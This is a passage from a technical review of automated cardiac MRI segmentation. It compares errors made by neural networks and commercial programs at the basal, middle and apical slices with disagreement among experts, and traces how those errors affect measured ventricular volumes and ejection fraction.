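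Even the experts differed from the reference at the base of the right ventricle in more than four out of ten readings. Software that disagreed at a similar rate would be performing about as well as they did. The problem is hard to see in averages over the whole stack, because the experts' decisions matched the reference on 98.8% of left ventricular slices at end-diastole and 95.9% of right ventricular ones.

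At end-diastole, 72% of the wrong basal decisions in the left ventricle were extra outlines, while 98% of those in the right ventricle were overlooked slices. A reviewer who tends to overlook the top of the right ventricle may also accept an automated result that omits it.

Gröschel and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups in the average accuracy of their volumes or ejection fractions. But in 11 of their 60 readings, the experts wrongly put the right ventricular ejection fraction below a clinical cut-off of 42%. The study had only six experts and ten scans, all from one scanner model, and technicians acquired the images after injecting contrast agent, which can make the borders harder to see.

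Larger studies of readers also find worse agreement for the right ventricle. *Reference ranges for cardiac structure and function using cardiovascular magnetic resonance* reports agreement between UK Biobank readers as an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. For end-diastolic volume it was 0.97 in the left ventricle and 0.92 in the right, and for end-systolic volume it was 0.88 and 0.77. The lower agreement at end-systole is consistent with readers having trouble with the moving base, but these figures cover whole ventricles, so they can't confirm the cause.

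### Does expert disagreement explain the software's errors?

If ambiguity alone explained the errors, software would fall short of expert agreement by about the same amount at every position. *Automated T1 and T2 mapping segmentation on cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (Kalapos, Szabó and colleagues, 2023) provides data to check this. The study used T1 and T2 maps, images in which each pixel's value is a magnetic property of the tissue that changes with swelling or scarring. The researchers' hospital takes these maps at one basal, one midventricular and one apical position. Three readers outlined the heart muscle in 239 maps from 40 patients, and the researchers compared a U-Net's outlines with those of each reader.

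| Comparison | Basal | Midventricular | Apical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, expert with expert | 92.6% | 91.0% | 88.1% |
| Dice, network with expert | 90.1% | 88.2% | 79.9% |
| Hausdorff distance, expert with expert | 2.5 mm | 2.6 mm | 2.9 mm |
| Hausdorff distance, network with expert | 3.6 mm | 3.5 mm | 7.4 mm |

The network's Dice score was 2.5 points below expert agreement at the base, 2.7 in the middle and 8.3 at the apex. The small size of the apex can't account for this, because the Hausdorff distance also rose more for the network between the middle and the apex, by 3.9 mm compared with 0.3 mm for the experts. Disagreement among experts therefore explains only part of the network's difficulty at the apex, and a reviewer can expect to find outlines there that all three experts would reject.

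Kalapos and colleagues point to the small size of the apical region and a shortage of apical training examples. The shortage was modest, with 245 apical maps compared with 293 midventricular ones, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. Their network, like the Berlin U-Net, processed each slice separately.

The good results at the base do not carry over to short-axis stacks. The hospital positions its basal map to avoid the outflow tract, and neither the readers nor the network had to decide whether the slice belonged to the ventricle. Without that decision to make, the experts agreed best at the base. The Berlin U-Net's basal outlines were also good once the choice of slice was set aside. But all the maps came from one hospital and one scanner, and readers who work together may agree more closely than readers from different hospitals.

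### Errors in the reference segmentations

Some differences between software and a reference come from faults in the reference, not from software errors or matters of judgement. Mariscal-Harana, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence tool for automated analysis*, audited the references in two clinical collections and in UK Biobank, ACDC, M&Ms and M&Ms-2. A program flagged cases with stacks that did not reach from base to apex, gaps between outlined slices, detached regions or implausible differences between the two ventricles. Four expert cardiologists then reviewed the flagged cases.

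They excluded 1.4% of the external cases. Among those from ACDC, M&Ms and M&Ms-2, the most common fault was a scan that lacked the basal slices. Other reference segmentations stopped short of the pulmonary valve. In one image, someone had labelled the right ventricle as muscle and had not labelled the left ventricular blood pool.

The true fault rate is probably higher than 1.4%, because the cardiologists reviewed only flagged cases. The 1.4% is also an average dominated by UK Biobank, which supplied more than two-thirds of the external scans, so the rate in a smaller collection could be higher.

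Faulty references and incomplete scans can make software look better or worse than it is:

| Problem at the base | What the software does | Recorded result | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan lacks the top slice | Outlines the remaining slices | No error | Measured volume too small |
| The expert overlooked the top slice | Also leaves it empty | No error | Slice missed |
| The expert overlooked the top slice | Outlines it correctly | Spurious slice | No error |
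| The expert outlined the atrium | Correctly leaves it empty | Missed slice | No error |

The truncated ACDC stacks are an example of the first problem, because a network tested on them never processes the most difficult slices.

A few faulty references can noticeably change a basal score. Suppose software outlines the right slices in ten hearts and scores 0.93 on every slice that the expert also outlined. In one heart, the expert overlooked the top slice. If slices that only the software outlined count towards the basal group, as in the Berlin study, the group has 11 slices, and one scores 0. The basal average falls to 0.85, although the software was right to outline that slice.

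A consistent drawing style can have a similar effect. The network that Mariscal-Harana and colleagues tested in 2023 made its largest errors in healthy people, most of whom came from UK Biobank. The researchers suspect that the errors came from how the hearts were outlined rather than from the hearts themselves, because UK Biobank trained its readers to follow one strict procedure, while the network had learned from more varied outlines drawn at two British hospitals.

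### What a reviewer needs besides a warning

Hadler and colleagues (2025) distinguish between disagreements caused by images that are hard to interpret and those caused by differences in drawing technique. They suggest looking for improvements earlier in the imaging process to address the first kind. Readers can address the second by agreeing on a rule.

Experts disagree about how to outline the heart muscle on MRI scans. Moody, Hudsmith and colleagues (2019), in *Variation in cardiovascular magnetic resonance myocardial contouring*, surveyed 55 centres in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In routine reports, 56% of respondents traced around the trabeculae and papillary muscles in detail, and 44% drew a smooth outline. The researchers then applied both methods to 20 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The average ejection fraction was 78%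 with detailed outlines and 70% with smooth ones, and switching from detailed to smooth outlines moved nine patients from an abnormally high value to a normal one. If a reviewer prefers detailed outlines and the software draws smooth ones, almost every slice will seem to need correction, even though the software is following an accepted convention.

If a hospital has not chosen between the 50% rule and tracking the wall, two reviewers warned that the basal slice is often wrong could correct it in opposite ways. A written rule helps but does not settle every case. Gröschel and colleagues taught the 50% rule to their beginner and intermediate readers, who still made the wrong basal decision in 28% to 39% of left ventricular readings. The study had no untaught group, so it can't show how many mistakes the teaching prevented.

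Long-axis views, the lengthwise images that include the four-chamber view, can settle some of these cases because they show the valve. Software can mark where each short-axis slice crosses them. In an invented example, the slices are 8 mm thick with centres 10 mm apart, and the valve is parallel to them. At end-diastole the valve is 4 mm above the centre of the top slice, so the whole slice is in the ventricle. By end-systole the valve has moved 12 mm towards the tip, so the top slice is entirely in the atrium, and the second slice has its upper 2 mm in the atrium and its lower 6 mm in the ventricle. With the long-axis view, the hospital's rule is needed only for the second slice at end-systole.

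Only 26% of respondents to the survey by Moody and colleagues used software that tracks the valve in this way. A difference in breathing between the two sets of images can still make the comparison unreliable. A long-axis view shows where the cavity ends at the apex, and Schulz-Menger and colleagues recommend measuring apical wall thickness on long-axis images.

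## Tests of trained networks on familiar and unfamiliar heart scans

Errors at the ends of the ventricles also occur when a network processes scans from the clinic that supplied its training data, so unfamiliar scanners and hospitals don't fully explain them. In the Berlin study by Ammann and colleagues, all the training and test scans came from one clinic and one scanner, but the average error was still 4.2 ml per slice at the base, compared with 0.9 ml in both the middle and the apex. Apical errors were small in millilitres, but the outlines fitted poorly. On apical slices that both the expert and the network had outlined, the average Dice score was 67.6%, compared with 89.8% in the middle.

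So errors concentrate at both ends even when the site doesn't change. Most of the evidence on what a change of site adds comes from networks that researchers tested between 2019 and 2023. Their scores are a poor guide to how accurate current software is, but they are still useful for comparing familiar scans with unfamiliar ones.

### Three networks in one clinic

Ammann and colleagues trained three networks on the same scans with the same procedure. The first was the U-Net described earlier, and the second was a fully convolutional network (FCN), which enlarges its summaries back to full size in a single step. The third, MultiResUNet, is a more elaborate U-Net that the researchers chose because they expected steadier results on difficult images. All three had trouble in the same places. They made the same mistakes on difficult slices, and the researchers could not tell which network had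 made a given error. Running a second network trained on the same scans would therefore be a poor way to catch errors.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the volume error caused by wrongly outlining or skipping a slice. For the left ventricular blood pool, the U-Net's average error on the 69 basal slices was 3.7 ml, or about 255 ml in total. The network and the expert both outlined 50 of those slices. If the average error on these 50 was 1 to 2 ml, the average on the other 19, which only one of them outlined, was 8 to 11 ml. Slices in the middle of the ventricle had an average error of 0.5 ml, so by this estimate one wrong decision at the base added more error than all the middle slices of a ventricle combined.

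If the precision and recall labels are swapped, the percentages also show which way the networks erred. The expert outlined 58 basal slices for each ventricle.

| Network | Left ventricle, missed | Left ventricle, extra | Right ventricle, missed | Right ventricle, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 8 | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| FCN | 3 | 15 | 20 | 9 |
| MultiResUNet | 9 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 33 | 55 | 29 |

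As a group, the networks outlined too many slices of the left ventricle and too few of the right. The human readers in the study by Gröschel and colleagues tended to do the same at end-diastole. Both studies came from the same Berlin group, so a shared way of outlining could partly explain the similarity.

When the U-Net chose the correct basal slice, it outlined the left ventricle well but the right ventricle poorly. In the right ventricle, basal slices that both the U-Net and the expert had outlined scored only 58.1%, compared with 90.1% for middle slices, and the average Hausdorff distance at the base was 18.2 mm. Ammann and colleagues note that a fold of muscle divides the base of the right ventricle into an inflow and an outflow part, so only some of the visible blood may belong to the ventricle. A reviewer therefore needs to check the shape of the outline there as well as the choice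 of slice.

Errors at the apex were often small but strange. The networks sometimes confused the two ventricles or outlined something outside the heart. Where the muscle was thin, they drew it in fragments or in the wrong place. These errors hardly affect the volumes, but they would matter to anyone measuring the thickness of the apical wall.

The MultiResUNet also had a fault that checking the ends of the left ventricle would not reveal. It underestimated the ventricle's volume by an average of 8.2 ml at end-diastole and 10.6 ml at end-systole, which raised the ejection fraction by 3.7 percentage points. Its missed and extra basal slices nearly balanced out, so the shortfall probably came from outlines that were slightly too tight. In the middle of the ventricle, where no single slice would have looked alarming, its error averaged 0.8 ml per slice, compared with 0.5 ml for the U-Net.

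### One network on three collections

Mariscal-Harana and colleagues compared results on familiar and unfamiliar scans by slice position. They trained nnU-Net, a program that adapts the design and training of a U-Net to a given set of scans, on 3,382 scans from two British hospitals and used another 846 to monitor the training. They tested it on 456 further scans from the same hospitals, plus 321 from M&Ms and 100 from ACDC. The table gives the average Dice scores in per cent, using their 20/60/20 split of the outlined slices.

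| Structure | Test scans | Base | Middle | Apex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular blood | Training hospitals | 87.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 |
| | M&Ms | 84.4 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| | ACDC | 94.4 | 94.3 | 82.9 |
| Left ventricular muscle | Training hospitals | 79.8 | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| | M&Ms | 70.2 | 86.5 | 75.3 |
| | ACDC | 84.0 | 87.7 | 65.0 |
| Right ventricular blood | Training hospitals | 76.3 | 90.7 | 73.2 |
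| | M&Ms | 76.6 | 90.1 | 81.6 |
| | ACDC | 90.2 | 88.5 | 67.4 |

Scores for the middle of the heart hardly changed between the training hospitals' scans and the two external collections, falling by at most 2.2 points. Scores for the ends changed by as much as 14 points, but not in a consistent direction. Eight of the twelve end scores were higher on the external scans and four were lower.

For every structure, the end of the heart with the lowest score also changed, from the apex on the training hospitals' scans to the base on M&Ms. A hospital that ranked the two ends by Dice score could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two collections.

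In ACDC, the network segmented the two blood pools as well at the base as in the middle, with no significant difference. But the ACDC stacks are truncated, so the top fifth of the outlined slices lies lower in the heart, where the muscle is more likely to form a closed ring. These slices are easier to segment, so the high scores are not evidence that the network had learned to handle the valves.

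A difference in the slices might also explain the better apical scores on M&Ms, where the left ventricular blood pool rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. As in the earlier example, an outline that is 1 mm too small all the way round scores 0.82 on a disc with a radius of 6 mm. On a disc with a radius of 10 mm the same error scores

> 2 × 9² ÷ (10² + 9²) = 162 ÷ 181 ≈ 0.90

If the experts who outlined M&Ms stopped one slice earlier near the apex, or if the slices happened to cut the apex higher up, the score would rise by about this much even if the borders were no more accurate. This explanation is a guess because the study does not report the size of the apical outlines.

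The clearest loss on unfamiliar scans was in the score for basal muscle, which fell from 79.8% to 70.2% on M&Ms. The score for the blood pool inside it fell by only 3.1 points. If the network had simply outlined the wrong slices more often, both scores should have suffered. The muscle score probably fell further because the network drew the muscle badly or because the M&Ms experts followed a different rule for drawing it where the valve interrupts the ring.

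Average scores also hide how unevenly errors are spread across basal slices. For the left ventricular blood pool on familiar scans, the published average at the base was 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, compared with 6 points in the middle. If the network outlined 92% of basal slices as well as middle ones and scored 0 on the other 8%, the average would be about 87.3% and the standard deviation about 26 points. The real scores need not follow this pattern exactly, but it fits the published figures better than a slight inaccuracy on every basal slice. Under this pattern, a reviewer would find most basal outlines acceptable and about one in twelve badly wrong.

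### Two attempts to improve the ends

Mariscal-Harana and colleagues tried two remedies, training the networks on the British scans alone in both cases. In ordinary training, each batch contains a random selection of slices, so the network sees far more middle slices than basal or apical ones. One remedy made basal and apical slices up to 20 times as likely to appear as middle ones. This did little good, as half of the 18 scores for basal and apical slices (three structures at two ends in three collections) rose and half fell. All four statistically significant gains were in the right ventricle, and both significant losses were in the heart muscle.

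If the network did badly on basal and apical slices only because they were rare in the training data, repeating them should have helped more. But repeating slices does not add new hearts, so a larger variety of basal and apical examples might still help.

In the other remedy, one network classified each slice as basal, middle, apical or non-cardiac. One of three specialist networks, each trained on a single region, then outlined the cardiac slices from its region. Slices classified as non-cardiac went to the original general network, which could still outline a ventricle in them. The table shows the change in Dice score, in percentage points, relative to the general network alone.

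| Structure | Training hospitals, base / apex | M&Ms, base / apex | ACDC, base / apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular blood | +1.3 / +0.8 | +0.9 / +0.7 | −0.5 / +0.5 |
| Left ventricular muscle | +0.9 / +1.0 | +5.7 / +5.5 | +1.9 / +7.6 |
| Right ventricular blood | +1.0 / +1.6 | +2.4 / 0.0 | −1.4 / +5.7 |

Thirteen of the 18 changes were significant gains. Mariscal-Harana and colleagues also report a significant loss of 1.4 points in the basal right ventricle on ACDC, although they write that this approach gave significantly better results for all structures and collections.

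The largest gains came on unfamiliar scans. The specialist networks recovered 5.7 of the 9.6 points lost on the basal muscle in M&Ms, although they had not been trained on any M&Ms outlines. Different outlining rules can't easily explain that part of the loss, since the specialists were trained on outlines that followed the same British rules as the general network's. At least some of it was probably due to poor drawing by the general network.

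On familiar scans the improvement was modest. The basal left ventricular blood pool had scored 7.4 points below the middle, and the remedy would narrow that gap to about 6 points if the middle scores stayed the same. Part of the remaining gap came from slices sorted into the wrong region. When the researchers took the positions from the expert's outlines instead, the specialist networks had the potential to score higher. This is a reason to give software the position of the valves, for instance from a long-axis view, instead of estimating it from one short-axis slice. The researchers did not measure the effect on volumes or ejection fraction.

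### Scanner, disease and outlining rules

The three collections differ in scanner, patients and outlining rules all at once. Ugurlu, Puyol-Antón and colleagues separated some of these influences in *The Impact of Domain Shift on Left and Right Ventricle Segmentation* (2021). All 1,373 of their scans came from one London hospital trust, where an experienced cardiologist had outlined the blood pools, so the outlining rules should have varied little. The scans were taken on four scanner models, two made by Siemens and two by Philips.

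The researchers trained each network on 30 patients from one scanner and one disease group, then tested it on the other combinations. The groups were healthy hearts, a mix of dilated and similarly diseased hearts, and hearts with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. They used the hypertrophic group only for testing. The table gives the average Dice scores.

| Test scans | Left ventricle, end-diastole | Left ventricle, end-systole | Right ventricle, end-diastole | Right ventricle, end-systole |
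|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanner as in training | 0.944 | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.838 |
| Different scanner | 0.937 | 0.873 | 0.790 | 0.726 |

Switching to a new scanner barely changed the left ventricular scores but lowered the right ventricular scores by about 0.1. The right ventricular scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation at end-diastole of 0.21 on new scanners and 0.06 on the training scanner, so some scans must have been segmented very badly and others well. Switching to a different disease group made no significant difference.

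One network, trained on diseased hearts from the 3 tesla Philips scanner, accounted for much of the drop in scores on other scanners. Its published scores on other scanners average 0.72 across the test groups. The other four single-scanner networks average 0.87 on other scanners, only about 0.02 below their average on their own. The size of the scanner effect therefore depended heavily on which 30 patients a network had learned from. Successful transfer from one hospital to another also doesn't guarantee success in the other direction. The network trained on the Philips group scored 0.68 on healthy hearts from one of the Siemens scanners, while the network trained on those healthy hearts scored 0.87 on the Philips group.

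Thirty patients is a very small training set. When Ugurlu and colleagues took ten healthy patients from each of three scanners, the resulting network performed best overall. A single network trained on 1,064 patients from the three scanners matched the best results of the single-scanner networks and also did well on the fourth scanner. Variety in the training data removed most of the problem, at least within one hospital trust. The scores aren't broken down by slice position, so they don't show whether the right ventricular failures were at the base.

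Chen, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the generalizability of convolutional neural network-based segmentation on CMR images*, tested a network on scans that differed more from its training data. They trained a U-Net on 3,975 UK Biobank participants, most of them healthy and all scanned on one scanner model. They then tested it without further training on 100 ACDC patients and on 599 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the left ventricle and the aorta. The aortic stenosis dataset, BSCMR-AS, came from six British hospitals with nine types of scanner. The team compared the results with those of an earlier network it had trained on the same UK Biobank participants.

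| Test scans | Network | Left ventricular blood | Left ventricular muscle | Right ventricular blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Earlier | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| | Newer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | Earlier | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| | Newer | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BSCMR-AS | Earlier | 0.82 | 0.74 | no reference |
| | Newer | 0.89 | 0.83 | no reference |

The two networks scored identically on familiar scans, but one did much worse than the other on the external tests. A hospital choosing software therefore learns little from results on scans like the developer's own.

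Much of the difference came from how the researchers prepared the images. They resized every scan so that each pixel covered the same distance, and they randomly enlarged or shrank the hearts during training. In shorter training runs, leaving out the random scaling lowered the right ventricular Dice score on ACDC from 0.75 to 0.60, and leaving out the resizing lowered the muscle score on BSCMR-AS from 0.78 to 0.67. Neither omission made much difference on UK Biobank scans. A network trained on hearts of only one size in pixels can fail on any slice of a larger or smaller heart.

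The manufacturer made little difference to the newer network, which scored 0.89 for the left ventricular blood pool on Philips scanners and 0.88 on Siemens scanners. Disease mattered more than in the London study. On ACDC, the network scored 0.91 for the left ventricular blood pool in healthy hearts and 0.84 in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, where it could draw the thickened wall too thin and the blood pool too large. It scored only 0.74 for left ventricular muscle in patients with an abnormal right ventricle. Each ACDC group had 20 patients, so these averages are uncertain, but UK Biobank contains few hearts with these conditions for a network to learn from.

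Among the worst results, Chen and colleagues found difficulties with diseased hearts, poor images, and apical and basal slices. Their examples include a tiny apical cavity that the network failed to find, a basal slice at end-systole that it left unlabelled, a bright stripe of noise across the heart, and dark artefacts that disrupted the outline of the ventricle. They did not count the failures by position. For earlier evidence of errors in apical and basal slices, they cite Bernard, Lalande and colleagues' report on the ACDC challenge, *Deep Learning Techniques for Automatic MRI Cardiac Multi-structures Segmentation and Diagnosis*.

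The basal errors are hard to judge for two reasons. Three different groups of readers had outlined the three collections, and Chen and colleagues found that their labels for the right ventricle and the muscle differed considerably in basal slices. Some of the drop in accuracy on the external scans therefore comes from differences in labelling rules. The researchers also removed extreme values from the comparisons of volume and mass to keep them from distorting the spread. This excluded less than 3% of patients in each comparison, and many of those excluded had poor images. Removing them may be reasonable for estimating typical agreement, but it leaves out the patients whose results a reviewer most needs to catch.

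### Whether unfamiliar scans move the errors

The results by position from Mariscal-Harana and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar scans mostly contained a different mix of easy and difficult slices, rather than adding errors at the ends of the heart or spreading them into the middle. Middle scores stayed almost constant, and end scores rose about half the time. In one collection, they rose because the most difficult slices were missing. Only the basal muscle scores on M&Ms appear to show an existing weakness getting worse. But the network was trained on scans from thousands of patients with a wide range of heart disease, so M&Ms and ACDC may not have been very unfamiliar to it.

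Larger changes can do more damage than the ends could account for. In the ten-slice heart tabulated at the beginning, suppose software misses two slices at each end at end-diastole and outlines the other six perfectly. The missing slices contain 47 of the 150 cm² of outlined area, so the Dice score for the whole ventricle is

> 2 × 103 ÷ (150 + 103) ≈ 0.81

An average far below this means that the network is also failing on middle slices, in some or all patients. The earlier UK Biobank network, for example, averaged 0.68 for the right ventricle on ACDC, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so it must have failed almost completely on some scans.

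Contrast-enhanced scans are a more extreme case. Doctors take them some minutes after an injection to look for scars, and the brightness of the blood and muscle depends on the delay. Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2021), in *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging*, trained a U-Net on such scans from Dijon. Without data augmentation, its Dice score for the left ventricle was 0.85 on other Dijon patients, 0.54 at one hospital in Barcelona, 0.32 at another and 0.30 at a hospital in Shanghai. Augmenting the training images with changes in shape and brightness raised the three external scores to 0.68, 0.62 and 0.72, but lowered the Dijon score to 0.78.

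The researchers describe apical and basal slices as more error-prone and show examples, but errors confined to those slices could not have lowered the average to 0.30. The comparison with the ten-slice heart is rough, because the contrast-enhanced scores include the muscle, which usually scores lower than the blood pool. Still, scores fell by more than 0.5 from the Dijon scans to the Shanghai scans, which is too much for errors in the end slices alone to explain.

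Further training on a few local examples reversed most of the drop in score. For one Barcelona hospital, training on a single patient's scans raised the score to 0.76, close to the 0.79 of a network trained entirely on that hospital's scans. This suggests that differences in anatomy were not the main obstacle, since a network can learn much more from one patient about how a hospital's images look than about how hearts vary.

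A reviewer should therefore start by quickly checking one middle slice at each of the two moments. If those outlines are good, the remaining errors are likely to be at the ends of the stack, and those at the base affect volume most. If the outlines are poor, errors may be anywhere, so the reviewer should check the whole stack or outline it again. Even when the middle slices look good, the network may still have a small bias like that of the MultiResUNet.

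### Anatomically impossible outlines

A clinician can recognise some errors without knowing where an expert would have drawn the border. *Cardiac MRI Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2019) gives the examples of a left ventricle touching the background and a right ventricle in two separate pieces. The first is impossible in a middle slice because a ring of muscle surrounds the blood in the left ventricle.

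An expanded version of that work, *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2020), counted such results in the ACDC test set, which contains 1,076 images from 50 patients. It compared the counts for 11 segmentation methods, ten of them from entrants to the challenge, before and after a correction step that replaces impossible shapes with possible ones. This step can follow any segmentation method. According to the 2019 paper, networks with knowledge of heart shapes built in still produced impossible outlines.

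Each method's total measures how often the software violates anatomy, but is a poor measure of clinical harm. A single misplaced pixel can open a gap in the muscle ring without changing the volume. Shape rules applied to single slices would miss many of the wrong slice decisions that changed the measured volume by 8 to 11 ml each in Berlin, because an outline around the atrium can be smooth, round and plausible, and an empty basal slice contains no shape to test. The rules may also raise false alarms at the base, where the valves interrupt the muscle ring in a real heart.

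Simple corrections have similar limits. Keeping only the largest connected region, as in the Berlin study, removes a stray second region labelled as right ventricle. But if the network has mistaken another structure for the ventricle, the largest region may be the wrong one.

### Foundation models

Newer designs often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a vast, varied collection of images. *CardioSAM* (Jain, 2026) uses the image-processing half of such a model, which other researchers had adapted to medical images. Jain left its weights unchanged and trained only a new half that turns its output into heart outlines. On ACDC he reports an average Dice score of 93.4%, compared with 89.5% for nnU-Net.

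Both the training and the test patients came from ACDC, and the scores are not broken down by slice position, so the result doesn't show how well the network would do at the base or in another hospital. In Jain's analysis of errors, the most common disagreement was over whether to count the papillary muscles as blood, in 15% of cases, followed by slightly inaccurate borders in 12%. Choosing the wrong basal slice is not listed, but a collection whose stacks stop short of the full base gives few chances for that error.

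Jain also concludes that the network surpasses the agreement between experts, which he puts at 91.2%. But a higher score against the reference outlines does not make the network more accurate than either expert, because a network trained on one set of outlines can learn the habits behind them, whereas two experts may each follow a different defensible rule. The number of test patients is unclear. Jain describes a fixed test group of 15 patients but also repeated cross-validation, in which every patient is in the test group at some point, and his breakdown by severity covers all 150.

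In the Berlin comparison, three architectures made the same errors at the base, which gives some reason to doubt that a new architecture alone will solve the problem there. Ammann and colleagues attribute more influence to the data and the training procedure. A foundation model changes those too, because it is trained on far more images than any heart collection contains. Testing whether that helps a network tell the ventricle from the atrium on a slice through the valves would require complete stacks from several hospitals, with separate scores for basal slices and for the decision to outline them.

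## Vendor software compared with expert outlines

Hospitals mostly buy their segmentation software, so tests of researchers' own networks may be a poor guide to how a given hospital's program performs. In their 2026 vendor comparison, Hadler and colleagues tested two commercial products, cvi42 (Circle Cardiovascular Imaging) and Medis Suite AI (Medis Medical Imaging Systems). They also tested a research application from Siemens Healthineers that runs on the scanner.

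The researchers ran all three with default settings and did not correct the output. An experienced reader drew the reference outlines by hand, and a senior cardiologist reviewed them. Of the 346 people in the analysis, 103 were healthy, 30 had thickened left ventricular muscle, and 31 had dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the ventricle is enlarged and pumps weakly. The other 182 had other heart disease but normal left ventricular function.

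Averaged over the whole group, every program's volumes, ejection fractions and muscle mass fell within the researchers' tolerance ranges, but the results by position were much less alike.

### Opposite errors at the base

The table shows how often each program outlined an extra basal slice or missed one, as a percentage of basal slices.

| Structure and error | cvi42 | Medis | Siemens research program |
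|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular blood, extra | 10.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Left ventricular blood, missed | 3.5 | 4.9 | 40.5 |
| Left ventricular muscle, extra | 17.3 | 23.1 | 3.1 |
| Left ventricular muscle, missed | 2.9 | 3.5 | 39.0 |
| Right ventricular blood, extra | 24.1 | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| Right ventricular blood, missed | 5.3 | 18.8 | 31.8 |

Reviewers using cvi42 should mostly expect to delete basal outlines. With the Siemens program, the more likely problem is a slice with a missing outline. Medis resembled cvi42 in the left ventricle, but in the right ventricle it missed more slices than it wrongly outlined.

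These vendor programs often erred in opposite directions, unlike the three Berlin networks described earlier, which were all trained on the same scans and tended to fail together. Running two vendor programs and comparing their outlines might therefore reveal doubtful basal slices, though Hadler and colleagues did not test this. Disagreement would not show which program was right.

The right ventricular outlines at the base were also badly shaped. Their average Hausdorff distance was 24 mm for cvi42, 49 mm for Medis and 17 mm for the Siemens program. Since 49 mm is about the width of a left ventricle, some Medis outlines must have been around the wrong structure or reached far into it.

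In the middle of the heart, average Dice scores were 93 to 94% for left ventricular blood, 83 to 85% for muscle and 87 to 91% for the right ventricle. The programs missed at most 1% of middle slices. They could not add any, because middle slices are defined as those between the expert's two end slices.

At the apex, Dice scores ranged from 40 to 64%, and the programs missed 16 to 38% of slices, depending on the structure. These errors were small in absolute terms. The average absolute area difference was below 1 cm² for left ventricular blood, or about 0.6 ml at a slice spacing of 7 mm, and at most 1.6 cm² for muscle.

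### How the errors reach volumes and mass

The next table gives each program's average difference from the expert. A plus sign means that the program's value was higher.

| Measurement | cvi42 | Medis | Siemens research program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, end-diastolic volume (ml) | +0.5 | +1.4 | −7.8 |
| Left ventricle, end-systolic volume (ml) | +0.6 | +0.1 | −6.4 |
| Left ventricle, stroke volume (ml) | −0.1 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
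| Left ventricle, ejection fraction (points) | −0.3 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Left ventricular mass (g) | +9.4 | +6.0 | −1.6 |
| Right ventricle, end-diastolic volume (ml) | +6.8 | +1.5 | −4.9 |
| Right ventricle, end-systolic volume (ml) | +1.2 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Right ventricle, stroke volume (ml) | +5.6 | −2.4 | −6.6 |
| Right ventricle, ejection fraction (points) | +1.3 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

The Siemens program's left ventricular volumes were about 7 ml too small, and a rough calculation shows where the blood went. Suppose a missed basal slice averages 10 cm² over the two moments and the slices are 7 mm apart. Missing 40.5% of them lowers the average volume by

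> 0.405 × 10 × 0.7 ≈ 2.8 ml

The program also drew the blood pool 0.5 cm² too small on the average middle slice. In a heart with eight middle slices, that removes

> 8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.8 ml

On these assumptions, slightly tight outlines in the middle slices reduce the measured volume as much as the missed basal slices do, so restoring every missed slice would still leave much of the bias.

A small average error in muscle mass can also hide missed slices. The Siemens program missed the muscle on 39% of basal slices, yet its average mass was only 1.6 g too low. Missing a slice with 10 cm² of muscle lowers a patient's measured mass by about 7 g, which at that rate is nearly 3 g averaged over all patients. The program's outlines on the middle slices were slightly too thick, which offset part of the loss.

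In the 2025 test of a commercial product, Hadler and colleagues traced the same kind of compensation to outlining errors in the images. The product often omitted the basal muscle but extended the muscle outline into the blood pool in the middle slices, so the total mass stayed within tolerance. A reviewer who added only the missing basal muscle would make the mass less accurate.

### Why the ejection fraction can look right

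Missing or tight outlines at both moments make both volumes too small. The errors cancel in the stroke volume if they are equal in millilitres, and in the ejection fraction if they are equal as percentages. For the heart in the earlier examples, with volumes of 150 and 60 ml, subtracting the Siemens program's average errors gives 142.2 and 53.6 ml. The stroke volume falls by only 1.4 ml, and the ejection fraction rises from 60% to 62.3%, close to the average rise of 2.1 points that Hadler and colleagues measured.

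The errors also tended to cancel within individual patients. For this program, the standard deviation of the errors was 13.3 ml at end-diastole and 9.1 ml at end-systole. If the two errors had been unrelated, the errors in stroke volume would have had a standard deviation of about 16 ml:

> √(13.3² + 9.1²) ≈ 16.1 ml

The published figure was 10.4 ml, so a patient whose volume was too small at one moment usually had too small a volume at the other.

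The volumes themselves are still biased, however. If a hospital switched from cvi42 to the Siemens program between two scans, the average end-diastolic volume would appear to shrink by 8.3 ml even if the hearts had not changed.

The errors do not always cancel. The Siemens program made the right ventricle too small at end-diastole and slightly too large at end-systole, so the two errors added up in the stroke volume, as the left ventricular errors did in the 2025 test. The article's text describes the right ventricular ejection fractions as unbiased, but its table shows average errors of 1.3 to 2.4 points, each significantly different from zero.

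Errors in single patients can also be large even when the average error is small. For cvi42, the errors in left ventricular ejection fraction averaged −0.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they are 8 points or more in about one patient in twenty. Errors of this size matter for patients near the 35% cut-off used when deciding whether to implant a defibrillator.

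*AI Based CMR Assessment of Biventricular Function* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared three commercial programs with a clinical expert in 200 patients. Depending on the program, the ejection fraction had a 10% error in 5 to 18% of left ventricles and 23 to 43% of right ventricles. The programs put 80 to 86% of patients in the same left ventricular category as the expert did.

### Errors that a check of the ends would miss

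Checking only the basal and apical slices would not have fixed the mass from cvi42. On the average middle slice, its muscle outline covered 1.0 cm² too much. Over eight slices that comes to

> 8 × 1.0 × 0.7 × 1.05 ≈ 5.9 g

or well over half of the program's average excess of 9.4 g.

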